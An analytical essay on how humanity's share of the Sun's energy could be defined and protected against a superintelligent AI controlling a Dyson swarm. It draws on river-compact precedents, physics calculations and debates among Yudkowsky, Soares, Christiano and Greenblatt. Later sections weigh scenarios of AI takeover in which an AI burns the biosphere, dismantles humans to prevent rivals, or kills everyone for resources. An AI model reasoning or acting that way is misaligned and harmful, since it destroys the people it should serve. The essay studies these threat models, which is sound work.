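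Harry simulated star lifting, the removal of matter from the Sun, with MESA, a standard computer code for the evolution of stars. The simulated rate was 5 × 10^19 kilograms a year, about a twentieth of the mass of Ceres, which would remove 13% of the Sun's mass over 5.1 billion years. This would take around 1% of the Sun's output, and the collectors would take 0.7% of Mercury's mass. The aim is to keep Earth habitable as the Sun ages and brightens. In the simulation, Earth stays in the habitable zone, the range of distances where a planet can keep liquid water, for 9.2 billion years with star lifting and 1.7 billion without it. Harry doubts that anyone could keep a swarm of collectors free of runaway collisions for so long, and the simulation doesn't cover that problem.

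The simulation also gives the Sun's output and Earth's distance from it at the end of the main sequence, the stage in which the Sun burns hydrogen in its core. Those figures show how much power each form of share would deliver, in units of 10^17 watts (own calculations).

| Form of share | Today | Untouched Sun, 4.7 billion years from now | Lifted Sun, 5.1 billion years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
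| Fixed amount | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| One part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Partition: the light that falls on Earth | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The partition delivers the least sunlight under the lifted Sun because a lighter Sun has a weaker pull, which widens Earth's orbit by 15%. Yet Earth is habitable in that column and far too hot in the one before it. In Harry's simulation, the planet leaves the habitable zone when the Sun is only about 10% brighter than now. A share meant to keep Earth habitable therefore needs a maximum as well as a minimum, which a fixed amount can set and a percentage cannot.

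Star lifting can also make a proportional share meaningless. The light output of a Sun-like star is roughly proportional to the fourth power of its mass. If an AI removed half of the Sun, the remainder would give off about a sixteenth as much light, Earth would drift out to twice its present distance, and the planet would receive a sixty-fourth of today's sunlight. Humans could still be receiving their full "one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output". Meanwhile, the AI would own half a Sun of fuel and burn it in reactors whose output no clause covers. It would have good reason to do this, since fusing a kilogram of solar gas releases about two thousand times the energy needed to lift a kilogram off the Sun (own calculations).

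An owner could dim the Sun without taking anything from it. *Preserving the Sun from the Cold by a Perfectly Reflecting Dyson Sphere* (Page, 2022) considers a mirrored shell that sends all the sunlight back. The returned energy makes the Sun swell and cool, because a body held together by its own gravity loses temperature as it gains energy. Its nuclear burning slows, and with a shell about the size of Earth's orbit, its hydrogen would last for an extremely long time. Page offers this as a thought experiment and estimates that the adjustment would take tens of millions of years. In the work Page cites, shells that return only part of the light generally dim a star by less than half. Because the stronger party could change the Sun's output, a treaty share stated as a percentage of that output is safe only if it also has a minimum in watts.

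### Raw energy and useful work

Watts of different kinds are not interchangeable. To get work out of heat, a machine has to let the heat flow from something hot to something colder, and the most it can extract is the fraction

1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, shows that this limit, which engineers know as the Carnot efficiency, also holds for a sphere of machines around a star, provided the machines handle light in the cleverest way physics allows. The Sun's surface is at about 6,000 kelvin and a sphere at Earth's distance would sit near 300, so the best possible efficiency is 1 − 300/6,000, or 95%. For engines that first turn the light into heat, Wright uses a stricter rule, with a square root over the ratio of temperatures, which gives 78% (own calculation).

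The work ends up as waste heat too. A sphere that stored the energy would soon tear itself apart, so it must radiate everything it takes in unless it beams power away. An AI that captured the Sun's whole output would re-emit it as infrared light, with the same number of watts but almost none of the usefulness.

That creates a loophole in any share written in plain watts. Panels surrounding Earth at about 5 °C would radiate as much power onto it as the Sun does now (own calculation). The oceans would stay liquid, and an auditor who only added up watts would find nothing missing. But plants cannot live on infrared light at that temperature, and no engine could run on it, because Earth would have no colder sky to shed its heat to. The clause therefore has to specify either sunlight, with the Sun's range of wavelengths, or work, such as electric power.

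A percentage also depends on whether its base is the power captured or the power used. Some activities can use energy more than once, because the waste heat of one layer of machines can drive another, colder layer outside it. Wright calculates that five nested shells, at temperatures from 1,000 kelvin down to 10, could together do work equal to 3.56 times the star's output. "One per cent of the power the AI uses" could then be about three and a half times as much as "one per cent of the power the AI captures", so humanity and the AI would prefer different readings.

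For people who live as software, power alone is an incomplete measure of a share, even when the energy is of equal quality. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information falls with temperature, so at that limit a computer at 30 kelvin does about ten times as much as one at 300 kelvin on the same power. The colder computer needs about 10,000 times the radiating area, because the heat a surface radiates scales with the fourth power of its temperature. Two parties with equal power and unequal matter would therefore be able to do unequal amounts of thinking. The gap is smaller than the difference in matter suggests, since Wright estimates that doubling the mass of a large sphere adds only about 20% to its computing.

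### What rivers teach about fixed and proportional shares

States have divided rivers for a century, and dividing a star poses the same problem. The party upstream can take what it likes before any water reaches the party downstream. A superintelligence with collectors between Earth and the Sun would be upstream of humanity.

The best-known fixed shares are on the Colorado River, which seven US states divided in 1922. The text, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado River compact*, gives the upstream and downstream basins 7.5 million acre-feet a year each "in perpetuity". An acre-foot is the water that covers an acre one foot deep, about 1,233 cubic metres. The upstream states also agree not to cause the flow at Lee Ferry to fall below 75 million acre-feet in any ten consecutive years. The negotiators treated the river's flow as dependable, but it was not. The Colorado River Research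 Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) puts natural flow this century at 21% below the twentieth-century average, and at only 10.3 million acre-feet a year over the last seven years.

If the downstream basin received its full 7.5 million out of 10.3, the upstream basin would be left with 2.8 million. An equal split would give each 5.15 million (own calculations, leaving aside the water owed to Mexico). The fixed amount puts the whole shortage on the upstream basin. When the upstream states divided their portion in 1948, they mostly used percentages: 51.75% for Colorado, 23% for Utah, 14% for Wyoming and 11.25% for New Mexico.

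*Climate Change and the Stability of Water Allocation Agreements* (Ansink and Ruijs, 2007) models how the choice between a fixed amount and a percentage affects whether a deal lasts. An upstream country passes water to a downstream one in return for a regular payment, and no court can enforce the deal. If the upstream country keeps the water one year, the downstream country stops paying for several years, so the upstream country weighs the extra water against the lost payments. In the paper's worked example, the river carries 40 units in an average year and each country expects 20. If the downstream country is promised a fixed 20, the upstream country does better by cheating whenever the flow falls below 32.9. Under a half-and-half split, it does better by cheating only when the flow falls below 25.6. If the upstream country is the one with the fixed amount, it never gains by cheating.

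The journal version, *Climate change and the stability of water allocation agreements* (Ansink and Ruijs, 2008), again found the fixed downstream amount the least stable, but no longer found that a more erratic river always weakens an agreement. The earlier research it surveys mostly favours percentages. One study found that US states complied better with proportional compacts. But in another, on the Colorado, percentages lost more value than fixed amounts when average flow changed, mainly because the states had started from badly chosen percentages.

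Real droughts fit the pattern. States made 112 complaints about droughts and floods on shared rivers between 1950 and 2005, and 106 of them concerned droughts, according to a count cited in *Water sharing agreements sustainable to reduced flows* (Ambec, Dinar and McKinney, 2013). During the drought of 1998 to 2000, Israel told Jordan that it could not deliver the water a 1994 treaty had promised.

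By June 2026, the Colorado River was in its worst water year on record and the talks between the states were deadlocked (Myskow, 2026, *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*). The river's old operating rules expire at the end of the year. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*, the states reached no consensus on what should replace them, and on 21 August the federal government issued its own decision, with detailed guidelines for 2027 and 2028 only.

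The downstream states of California, Arizona and Nevada face mandatory cuts, while Colorado does not (Thakore, 2026, *Colorado is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules*). *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (ABC15, 2026) puts Arizona's loss at 760,000 acre-feet a year, about 27% of its supply. Nevada could lose up to 213,556 acre-feet of its fixed 300,000 acre-foot allocation, or 71% (Heath, 2026, *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation*). Nevada sued within days, and Arizona has since joined the case. Experts quoted in *Everyone loses if the Colorado River compact heads to Supreme Court* (Thakore, 2026) said a court fight could be costly and unproductive.

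This differs slightly from the outcome Ansink and Ruijs modelled, because a federal government imposed the cuts and the upstream states did not have to break any agreement. But it shows that a fixed amount, written into law "in perpetuity", protected its owners badly once the total shrank, even though they could appeal to courts, which humans dealing with a superintelligence would not have.

The lesson from rivers applies only in part. Fixed amounts fail on rivers because they are a large part of the flow, so keeping the promise in a dry year is a real sacrifice for whoever is upstream. A fixed promise of Earth's sunlight would take less than a billionth of the Sun's output even if that output fell by half, so such a drop would not tempt an AI to break it. The AI might still break it because it wanted the last few watts, but a percentage would not protect against that either. Percentages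 are more useful to humans when the total grows and they want the amount they receive to grow with it.

Negotiators can also combine these forms. The 1996 treaty on the Ganges between India and Bangladesh splits the river equally when flow is low, guarantees Bangladesh a fixed amount in a middle band, and gives India a fixed amount and Bangladesh the rest when flow is high. Ambec and colleagues prove that if both the water and the payments depend on the flow in the right way, no country ever gains by defecting. Such a contract requires both sides to agree on the flow, which is easy at a river gauge and much harder when one side controls the source.

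### A sample clause

The Colorado compact is a good model of drafting, whatever the flaws in its arithmetic. It states the base (the river and its tributaries within the United States), the unit, the place of measurement ("one mile below the mouth of the Paria River") and the period, and it requires named officials to publish the annual flow. It also leaves gaps that a treaty over sunlight should avoid. It apportions "beneficial consumptive use" without defining the term. It only forbids the upstream states from causing a shortfall, so they can blame one on the climate. It also has no rule on water quality. In the early 1960s, salty drainage from Arizona farms damaged crops in Mexico but still counted towards the volume that a separate treaty had guaranteed. Infrared radiation from a lukewarm source might similarly count towards a guaranteed number of watts.

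A ten-year average suits a river with large reservoirs. For sunlight it would be disastrous, because an AI could leave Earth in darkness for a year and make up the total with nine years at 111% of normal. The clause below therefore averages Earth's light over a short period. It combines a fixed amount for the planet, a percentage for growth and a partition for territory. The billionth in paragraph 3 is only an example, equal to 3.8 × 10^17 watts today. That power is delivered as electricity away from Earth so that its waste heat doesn't warm the planet. "The operator" means the AI or AIs that control the collectors.

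An agreement could define humanity's share as an amount, a percentage and a place together. The operator would have to ensure that sunlight reaches the whole daylit side of Earth, 100 km above the surface, at a yearly average of 1,361 watts per square metre on a surface facing the Sun. The light would have to follow the seasonal rise and fall that Earth's orbit produced in 2026, to within 0.5% in any ten minutes, with an exemption for eclipses by the Moon. It would also have to match the Sun's 2026 spectrum to within 1% in every band from 300 to 2,500 nanometres. In addition, the operator would deliver one billionth of the solar base to humans as electric power, averaged over any thirty days, at stations they choose between 1.5 and 5 million km from Earth. The solar base is all the power the Sun radiates in every direction, plus all power that anyone obtains anywhere from matter removed from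 the Sun, and it would never be counted as less than 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Earth, the Moon and all space within 1.5 million km of Earth's centre would belong to humans, and nobody could obstruct the straight paths of sunlight to that region without their consent. These duties would have no end date and would bind the operator and its successors, including any that leave the solar system.

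## What it would cost the AI to leave Earth its sunlight

To leave Earth its sunlight, a Dyson swarm would have to give up more than the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches the planet. The Sun is not a point, so the hole in the swarm would have to be larger than that fraction implies. Most people nevertheless use the fraction as their estimate. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, puts it at 4.5 × 10^-10 of the AI's income, which is correct for the light that lands on the planet, and compares it to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. A reader who checked the arithmetic under the LessWrong copy of the essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, mentioned in passing that the Sun is "not nearly a point".

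### The size of the gap

The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth. To give Earth normal daylight, a swarm must keep clear every straight line between any part of the Sun's face and any part of Earth's sunlit side. Together those lines form a tapering tube, as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other. At a distance r from the Sun, the tube's radius is

ρ = R_sun(1 − r/D) + R_earth(r/D)

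where D is Earth's distance from the Sun. A swarm at distance r occupies a sphere of area 4πr², so the gap takes up the fraction (ρ/2r)² of it.

Armstrong and Sandberg place their collectors at Mercury's orbit, where r is 57.9 million km and r/D is 0.387. The gap there has a radius of

0.613 × 696,000 km + 0.387 × 6,378 km ≈ 429,000 km

and covers (429,000 / 115.8 million)² ≈ 1.4 × 10^-5 of the sphere. That is some 30,000 times the usual figure. The light passing through amounts to 5.3 × 10^21 watts, and the request to Arnault would rise from $77 to about $2.3 million. The price falls quickly as the swarm moves outward (own calculations).

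| Distance of the swarm from the Sun | Radius of the gap | Part of the sphere | Multiple of the usual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million km | 627,000 km | 4.4 × 10^-4 | 970,000 |
| 58 million km (Mercury's orbit) | 429,000 km | 1.4 × 10^-5 | 30,000 |
| 108 million km (Venus's orbit) | 197,000 km | 8.3 × 10^-7 | 1,800 |
| 1.5 million km short of Earth's orbit | 13,300 km | 2.0 × 10^-9 | 4.4 |
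| Earth's orbit | 6,378 km | 4.5 × 10^-10 | 1 |

A builder who relied on the usual figure for Earth's share of sunlight would leave a hole at Mercury's orbit only 4,900 km across, and only a thirty-thousandth of the Sun's face would be visible from Earth. Astronomers who study planets crossing distant stars use the rule that a star dims by the fraction of its disc that the planet covers. By that rule, noon on Earth would be about as bright as a dozen full Moons. *Yuti* (Bhowmick and Khaire, 2024) applies the rule to objects of any shape, including a half-built Dyson swarm, by scattering random points over the star's disc and counting how many the object hides.

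Wright calculates that a builder with limited material should put collectors as close to the star as the machinery can withstand, because stronger light matters more than the better efficiency of a colder machine. That is also where leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would give up the largest share of the Sun's output. At 15 million km from the Sun, the gap would take one part in 2,300.

### Catching the light that misses Earth

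Only one part in 30,000 of the light that passes through the gap at Mercury's orbit lands on Earth. The rest misses, because at Earth's distance the light is spread over a spot about 4.4 million km across, centred on the planet. A second layer of collectors, 1.5 million km from Earth on the sunward side, could catch nearly all the light that would miss. The hole in this layer would need a radius of only 13,300 km, and the AI would lose 7.7 × 10^17 watts, or 2 × 10^-9 of the Sun's output.

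To make this saving, the AI would need a second layer with about 15 trillion square kilometres of collector, 1/2,800 of the main swarm's area. Each square metre would receive 350 watts on average, compared with 9,100 at Mercury's orbit (own calculations), so an AI would cover the better sites first. The collectors would also have to keep pace with Earth. At 1.5 million km from Earth, the combined gravity of the Sun and Earth lets a small craft do this with little steering, but collectors spread over millions of kilometres would need constant steering.

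An outer layer could instead sit beyond Earth's orbit. It would need no hole, because sunlight would reach Earth first, but the layer's infrared would fall on Earth's night side.

The AI would also have to give up more sunlight if humans wanted a larger region lit. A gap cut for Earth alone would leave the half Moon about a fifth dimmer than now, because the Moon would be off to one side, with part of the Sun hidden from it. Protecting the sunlight of everything within 1.5 million km of Earth would require a gap of 7.6 × 10^-5 at Mercury's orbit, five and a half times the gap for Earth alone (own calculations).

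### A gap that moves

The gap has to follow Earth around the Sun, while the collectors travel on their own orbits. Every collector's orbital plane passes through the Sun, as Earth's does, so a collector on a tilted orbit crosses Earth's orbital plane twice in each revolution. It shades Earth only if Earth is in the same direction from the Sun at that moment.

The simplest remedy is for each collector to turn edge-on to the Sun while it passes through the gap. At Mercury's distance a collector moves at 48 km a second and the gap moves at 11.5 km a second. A collector orbiting over the Sun's poles would take at most about five hours to cross the gap, and would need to do so only about once every fifty years. One orbiting in the same plane as Earth would pass in front of the planet every 116 days, for up to six and a half hours each time (own calculations). A collector collects no energy while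 it is edge-on. Across a swarm with randomly tilted orbits, the lost light comes to 1.4 × 10^-5 of the swarm's total, the same as for a fixed hole. Armstrong and Sandberg do not think coordinating the collectors would be a major difficulty, since each would have plenty of energy for small course corrections.

The AI could also keep a ring clear so that Earth had an open view of the Sun throughout its orbit. If the Sun were a point, the ring would only need to be as wide as Earth appears from the Sun, and it would cover 4 × 10^-5 of the sphere. Because the Sun has a real width, a ring at Mercury's orbit must be 858,000 km wide and covers 0.74% of the sphere, which is 170 times the estimate for a point and 540 times the area of the moving gap (own calculations). In *What are efficient Dyson spheres probably made of?*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor calculated that a band 0.8 million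 km wide at Mercury's distance would completely hide the Sun from Earth, which is nearly the same width. Orbiting collectors cannot stay out of the ring, so each would have to turn edge-on every 44 days, but none would need to track Earth's position.

Some collectors might hover instead of orbiting. The design favoured in the same discussion is the statite, a thin sail on which the pressure of sunlight balances the Sun's gravity. Both forces weaken with distance at the same rate, so the same sail would work at almost any distance. The sails could hover almost edge to edge and capture nearly all the light. A perfect mirror would have to weigh no more than 1.5 grams per square metre, including its frame.

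A statite, or hovering solar sail, cannot simply turn edge-on to let Earth's sunlight past, because it would lose the light that holds it up. The line from the Sun to Earth takes up to 21 hours to sweep past a statite at Mercury's distance, and in that time the statite would fall about 110,000 km (own calculations). It would need to slide sideways instead, or have enough spare lift to climb back. Hovering collectors would still suit a permanent ring-shaped gap better than orbiting ones, because a builder could leave that ring empty.

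### If nobody leaves a gap

A swarm built without regard to Earth would dim the planet by an amount that depends on its optical depth τ, the total area of the collectors divided by the area of the sphere they occupy. If their positions are random, a line from the Sun to Earth crosses τ collectors on average, and the chance that it crosses none is e^(−τ). Earth therefore loses the fraction

1 − e^(−τ)

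of its sunlight. Wright uses the same expression for the fraction of the star's light that the swarm captures, so Earth's percentage loss equals the AI's percentage gain.

When the swarm's optical depth, τ, is small, the fraction of sunlight Earth loses is almost equal to τ. *Ground to Dust* (2025), a study of collisions in very large swarms, treats optical depths below about one as the fraction of the sky the swarm covers. At a τ of 0.01, a swarm captures 1% of the Sun's output, or 3.8 × 10^24 watts, and Earth loses 1% of its light. At 0.1 the loss is 9.5%, and at 1 it is 63%. Wright expects swarms that capture most of their star's light to have an optical depth of a few, because random orbits always leave some gaps and new collectors mostly shade existing ones. At a τ of 3, Earth would keep 5% of its sunlight.

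This formula gives an average over all directions, so a swarm with orbits close to one plane could dim Earth by more or less than the formula predicts. A belt in Earth's orbital plane could black out the planet while capturing only 0.74% of the Sun's output. A thin belt along Mercury's orbit, which is tilted by 7 degrees, would cross the Sun's face for about a week in early May and another in early November, when Mercury itself can pass in front of the Sun (own calculations). The amount of sunlight an AI captures therefore puts no firm limit on how much darker Earth could become.

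### Waste heat

A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would leave the planet dark but at about 5 °C, because the swarm's waste heat would deliver as much power to Earth as the Sun does now.

In the LessWrong discussion of Dyson spheres, one commenter supposed that a swarm would re-radiate only two-thirds of the Sun's energy and guessed that Earth would average −60 °C. The usual relation between power and temperature gives about −21 °C (own calculation). Even that much cooling would happen only if the AI sent the missing third out of the solar system, for example to launch probes.

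Adding a gap to the same swarm would make Earth too hot. The planet would receive its normal sunlight and an equal amount of infrared, as another reader of Yudkowsky's essay observed. Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight but would absorb nearly all of the infrared, so the temperature at which it radiates would rise by about 63 °C, from 255 to 318 kelvin (own calculation). An AI that wanted to keep Earth habitable would have to leave a gap and also direct its waste heat away from Earth.

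The same reader suggested an infrared shield. Seen from Earth, a swarm at Mercury's orbit would fill a circle 46 degrees across. A shield 1.5 million km away would need a radius of about 630,000 km to hide it, with a small hole in the middle for the Sun. The second layer of collectors that catches the stray sunlight would already be more than three times as wide as this shield. If that layer consisted of mirrors that reflected both sunlight and infrared, it could also serve as the shield. Black panels in the same place would be a bad substitute because, if they radiated equally from both faces, the sunlight they caught would be enough to warm Earth by more than 10 °C (own calculations).

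*Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, Dyson's 1960 paper, describes the mass of Jupiter spread two or three metres thick over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun. This shell would not block Earth's sunlight, but its inner surface would shine infrared on the planet from every direction. If the shell were black, it would heat Earth by 63 °C, the same as the inner swarm with a gap (own calculation).

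Peters (2025) found in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* that a sphere of solar panels could let life on Earth survive, and stay cool enough to work well, only if it lay beyond Earth's orbit. Smaller spheres would either run too hot or take too much of Earth's light, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. pv magazine reports that panels at Earth's distance from the Sun would reach about 400 kelvin and could convert at most 25% of the sunlight into electricity.

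Solar panels beyond Earth's orbit would be cooler than panels closer to the Sun, but a complete sphere of them would warm Earth by 140 °C. According to pv magazine, Peters concludes that a sphere beyond Earth's orbit would not endanger life, but this can be true only if the sphere is partial or the planet is artificially cooled. Peters proposes a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, covering 22% of the sky. It would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity, or 15.6 × 10^24 watts, and warm Earth by less than 3 °C, about as much as current global warming is on course to warm it.

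The low figure depends on how the panels shed heat. Panels that radiated equally from both faces would warm Earth by about 7 °C (own calculation). Peters's panels have a black coating on the outside, which lets them radiate most of their heat away from Earth.

The panels in this compromise would have nearly seven times the area needed to enclose the Sun at Mercury's orbit, but would capture only 4% of its power. They would contain 1.3 × 10^23 kg of silicon, two-fifths of Mercury's mass. Armstrong and Sandberg put silicate rock at only 30% of Mercury's mass, so the AI would have to mine something larger, such as Venus. Peters's result is best read as a warning about heat, not as the least an AI must give up to spare Earth, because steered collectors inside Earth's orbit could capture more power with less material.

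### Mirrors, lamps and habitats

The AI could also close the gap and light Earth some other way. This table gives the power it would forgo under each arrangement (own calculations).

| Arrangement | Power forgone (watts) | Part of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ring at Mercury's orbit | 2.8 × 10^24 | 7.4 × 10^-3 |
| Moving gap at Mercury's orbit | 5.3 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^-5 |
| Lamps for the whole planet | 1.0 × 10^18 | 2.7 × 10^-9 |
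| Moving gap with a second layer near Earth | 7.7 × 10^17 | 2.0 × 10^-9 |
| Perfect mirrors | 1.7 × 10^17 | 4.5 × 10^-10 |
| Sunlit habitats for eight billion people | 8 × 10^13 | 2.1 × 10^-13 |

With mirrors, the AI could in principle give up no more sunlight than the usual figure. The mirrors would take a small amount of sunlight and widen the beam until its rays were nearly parallel, so that almost all of it fell on Earth. But mirrors cannot make sunlight more intense than it is at the Sun's surface, so to replace the Sun at full strength, the last mirror must look at least as large in Earth's sky as the Sun does. It would have to be about 860,000 km across at Mercury's orbit, or 27,000 km across at 1.5 million km from Earth.

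Lamps are not subject to that limit, since a laser can be far brighter than the Sun's surface, and they could be much smaller than the mirrors. The figure in the table assumes that a third of the sunlight the AI sets aside becomes electricity and that half of the electricity becomes light. Lamps that supplied only the colours plants use would need less than half as much power, but the world would look and behave differently under them. Either kind of lamp would have to release its waste heat away from Earth.

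A contributor to the Dyson sphere discussion expects that an AI kind enough to spare Earth would also beam it some "reconstituted sunlight". Lamps would take few of the AI's resources, which supports this view if the AI cares about people at all. But they would make Earth more dependent on the AI than leaving a gap in the collectors for sunlight would. If the lamps failed, Earth would be dark within minutes. With a moving gap, a collector that failed and stopped turning edge-on would shade Earth for only a few hours at a time, so the light would fade gradually as more of them broke.

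Moving people would take the least power of all. Lifting eight billion people out of Earth's gravity, with ten tonnes of ship and supplies each, would take as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in eight hours. In orbit, each person would need 10 kilowatts of light to grow food.

These numbers don't include the cost of habitats. In the comments on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, one reader argues that an AI might care enough to spend a dollar on someone's survival and still let that person die. Air, food and protection are free on Earth, but in a dismantled solar system somebody would have to make them, and they would be complicated products. Another commenter thinks it would be far more efficient to scan people and run them as software than to save Earth. People who accepted a habitat or a life as software would give up the forests, the oceans and nearly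 every other living thing, which direct sunlight would have preserved.

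## What it would cost the AI to spare Earth itself

Leaving a gap in the swarm for Earth's sunlight would be a sacrifice for the AI only once the swarm existed. Long before then, the AI would need somewhere to build its first machines, and Earth already has mines, factories, power stations and launch sites. Limiting industry there so that people could go on living on the planet would delay everything that followed. Christiano considers the by-products of rapid industrial growth a much more important danger to people than the loss of sunlight.

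### What a delay loses

Galaxies are always slipping past the event horizon, so a late start puts some of them out of reach for good. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit for light at 16.5 billion light-years and calculates that it shrinks by about one light-year every year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so a year's delay loses the fraction

3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10

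or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. A month loses a twelfth of that, about 1.5 × 10^-11 (own calculation). Ord also counts the loss in galaxies, at three a year out of some 20 billion. Longer delays follow the same rate, with 0.02% gone after a million years and about 2% after a hundred million. Slower spacecraft lose nearly the same proportion by waiting.

Ord sees no need to rush, because a year spent making spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion would gain more than the delay lost. By the same reasoning, an AI could make up for a month's delay by launching its probes 1.5 millimetres per second faster (own calculation). Delay also wastes the starlight that nobody is collecting in the meantime. A month is 1.7 × 10^-11 of the Sun's remaining five billion years, so counting this wasted light would roughly double the loss.

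These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord warns that this is not settled, and the limits would have to be recalculated if the expansion stopped accelerating.

For an AI that means to settle other galaxies, nearly all the loss from sparing Earth comes from delay. A month's delay is a tiny loss, but giving up sunlight and matter is a far smaller one. Ord puts all the starlight within reach at about 4 × 10^46 watts. The Sun's entire output is one part in 10^20 of that, so a month's delay loses more than a billion times as much as giving up the whole Sun. Earth's matter is a smaller loss still, at no more than 6 × 10^-27 of the mass of the reachable stars (own calculations).

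### The biosphere as fuel

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has argued that an AI truly indifferent to life would use up the biosphere. Plants and animals contain chemical energy, and an AI that burned them could think faster or finish its probes sooner. Each day gained would let it reach galaxies it would otherwise miss. The Sun offers far more energy, but Soares says the AI can take both. An indifferent AI would use the biosphere as long as it yielded more energy than it took to collect.

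Soares recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That is roughly right for land. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon and would release about 2 × 10^22 joules if burned. This equals 34 years of world energy use at the 2019 rate, but only 32 hours of the sunlight that strikes Earth and about 50 microseconds of the Sun's output (own calculations). Forests would be worthless as fuel to an AI with a finished swarm but a substantial reserve for one just starting out, although coal, oil and gas in known deposits hold about twice as much energy and are much easier to gather. An AI with working fusion reactors would need neither forests nor fossil fuels.

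Only Earth's surface, with its factories and accessible ores, can speed up the early stages. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity would take about a week of the Sun's entire output, so the AI would need a nearly complete swarm before it could begin.

Soares also gives a reason unrelated to energy. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, and Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to take them apart than to make everything safe against a rival. One commenter replied that an AI could easily provide several superintelligent guards for each human being. If each of eight billion people had ten guards drawing a kilowatt apiece, the guards would use 8 × 10^13 watts, or about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output (own calculation). This reply is convincing for an AI with a swarm, but much less so for one that has only just taken control and has little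 power to spare.

### The heat limit

Even an AI that left every forest standing could make Earth unliveable with the waste heat of too much industry. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. By the fourth-power rule for radiation, adding a small percentage to that heat raises the temperature, measured from absolute zero, by a quarter of that percentage. For an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin and industry that releases 1% of the absorbed sunlight, the warming is

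288 / 4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.7 °C

At that level, industry would use 1.2 × 10^15 watts, about 65 times the world's energy use in 2019. Extra water vapour and melting ice would amplify the warming to nearly 2 °C over the following decades, if they responded as they do to warming from carbon dioxide (own calculations).

The limit applies to power from reactors, fuel or beams from space. Solar panels mostly use energy that would have warmed the ground anyway, but they take up land. Forethought's *The industrial explosion*, a study of how fast automated industry could grow, describes a scenario in which 5% of the sunlight that strikes Earth runs 100 trillion robots, each drawing 100 watts, like a human body. Panels that are 25% efficient would have to cover a fifth of the planet, an area equal to about two-thirds of its land. Fusion reactors supplying the same power would need far less room but would warm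 the surface by nearly 6 °C. If industry released as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, the eventual warming would be more than 50 °C (own calculations).

Oceans warm slowly, so exceeding the limit briefly would do less harm than exceeding it permanently. Even at that highest level, warming the top 50 metres of the sea by 10 °C would take more than two months (own calculation). Land and air heat up much sooner, and the factories would mostly be on land. An AI that exceeded the limit for a few days and then moved its industry into space might do limited damage, but staying for a year would leave little alive.

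### Where the month comes from

The delay the limit imposes depends on how soon the AI can do without Earth. Christiano guessed that keeping the planet liveable would slow an AI's expansion by "more like a month than a year". Another commenter later gave a very rough estimate of a month, reasoning that an AI could build its swarm from the Moon, Mercury and the asteroids, where weak gravity and practically no air make it easy to launch material. Christiano accepted a month as roughly right for not making Earth uninhabitable.

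The figure can be reconstructed from how self-copying industry grows. The AI sends a first load of machines, a seed, into space, where it doubles repeatedly. Launching it need not harm Earth. Lifting 100,000 tonnes out of Earth's gravity would take about as much energy as the world used in nine hours in 2019, even if only 1% of the energy reached the cargo (own calculation). But an AI that kept to the heat limit would have a smaller industry on Earth, and so a seed 100 times smaller, than one that let its industry grow until it released as much heat as the planet absorbs. Making up that difference takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings, so the delay is about 6.6 times the doubling time.

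Forethought estimates that robots directed by abundant AI would at first need about a year to double their numbers. As the technology improved, doublings could take weeks or days, since rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. This table shows how much a seed 100 times smaller would set the AI back at various doubling speeds (own calculations).

| Doubling time | Delay | Reachable volume lost |
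|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 1.2 × 10^-9 |
| 6 weeks | 9 months | 1.4 × 10^-10 |
| 5 days | 33 days | 1.7 × 10^-11 |
| 6 hours | 40 hours | 8 × 10^-13 |

Christiano's month therefore corresponds to industry that doubles about every five days. That is fast, though Forethought considers it physically possible. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan is much slower, with each five-year round multiplying the collectors several hundredfold. Starting from a smaller seed would delay that plan by most of a round, about four years, and lose 7 × 10^-10 of the reachable volume.

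The table also shows that the AI gives up even less by sparing Earth if machines multiply quickly, which is awkward for people who expect AI to transform the world almost overnight. Christiano has pointed out that on views like Soares's, the delay would be hours or days.

### A billionth and a trillionth

Christiano estimated that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everyone. A two-day delay would lose it about a trillionth, and a delay of five and a half years would lose it about a billionth. A month's delay falls within this range, at about 15 trillionths (own calculations).

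Christiano uses "kindness" to mean the share of its resources an AI would spend on what weak agents want. Most of the debate about kindness concerns the lower figure, a trillionth, which is a thousand times less than a billionth. Christiano describes this level as enough for a trivial effort on behalf of a weaker species but not for big sacrifices. An AI that cared about people only that much would not delay for a month to save Earth's climate, but it could still do something that took fewer resources.

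In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt expects that keeping people alive would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people physically alive without preserving Earth would take even less, since the AI could boil the oceans and put everyone in a shelter. Running people only as software might use about a trillionth or less.

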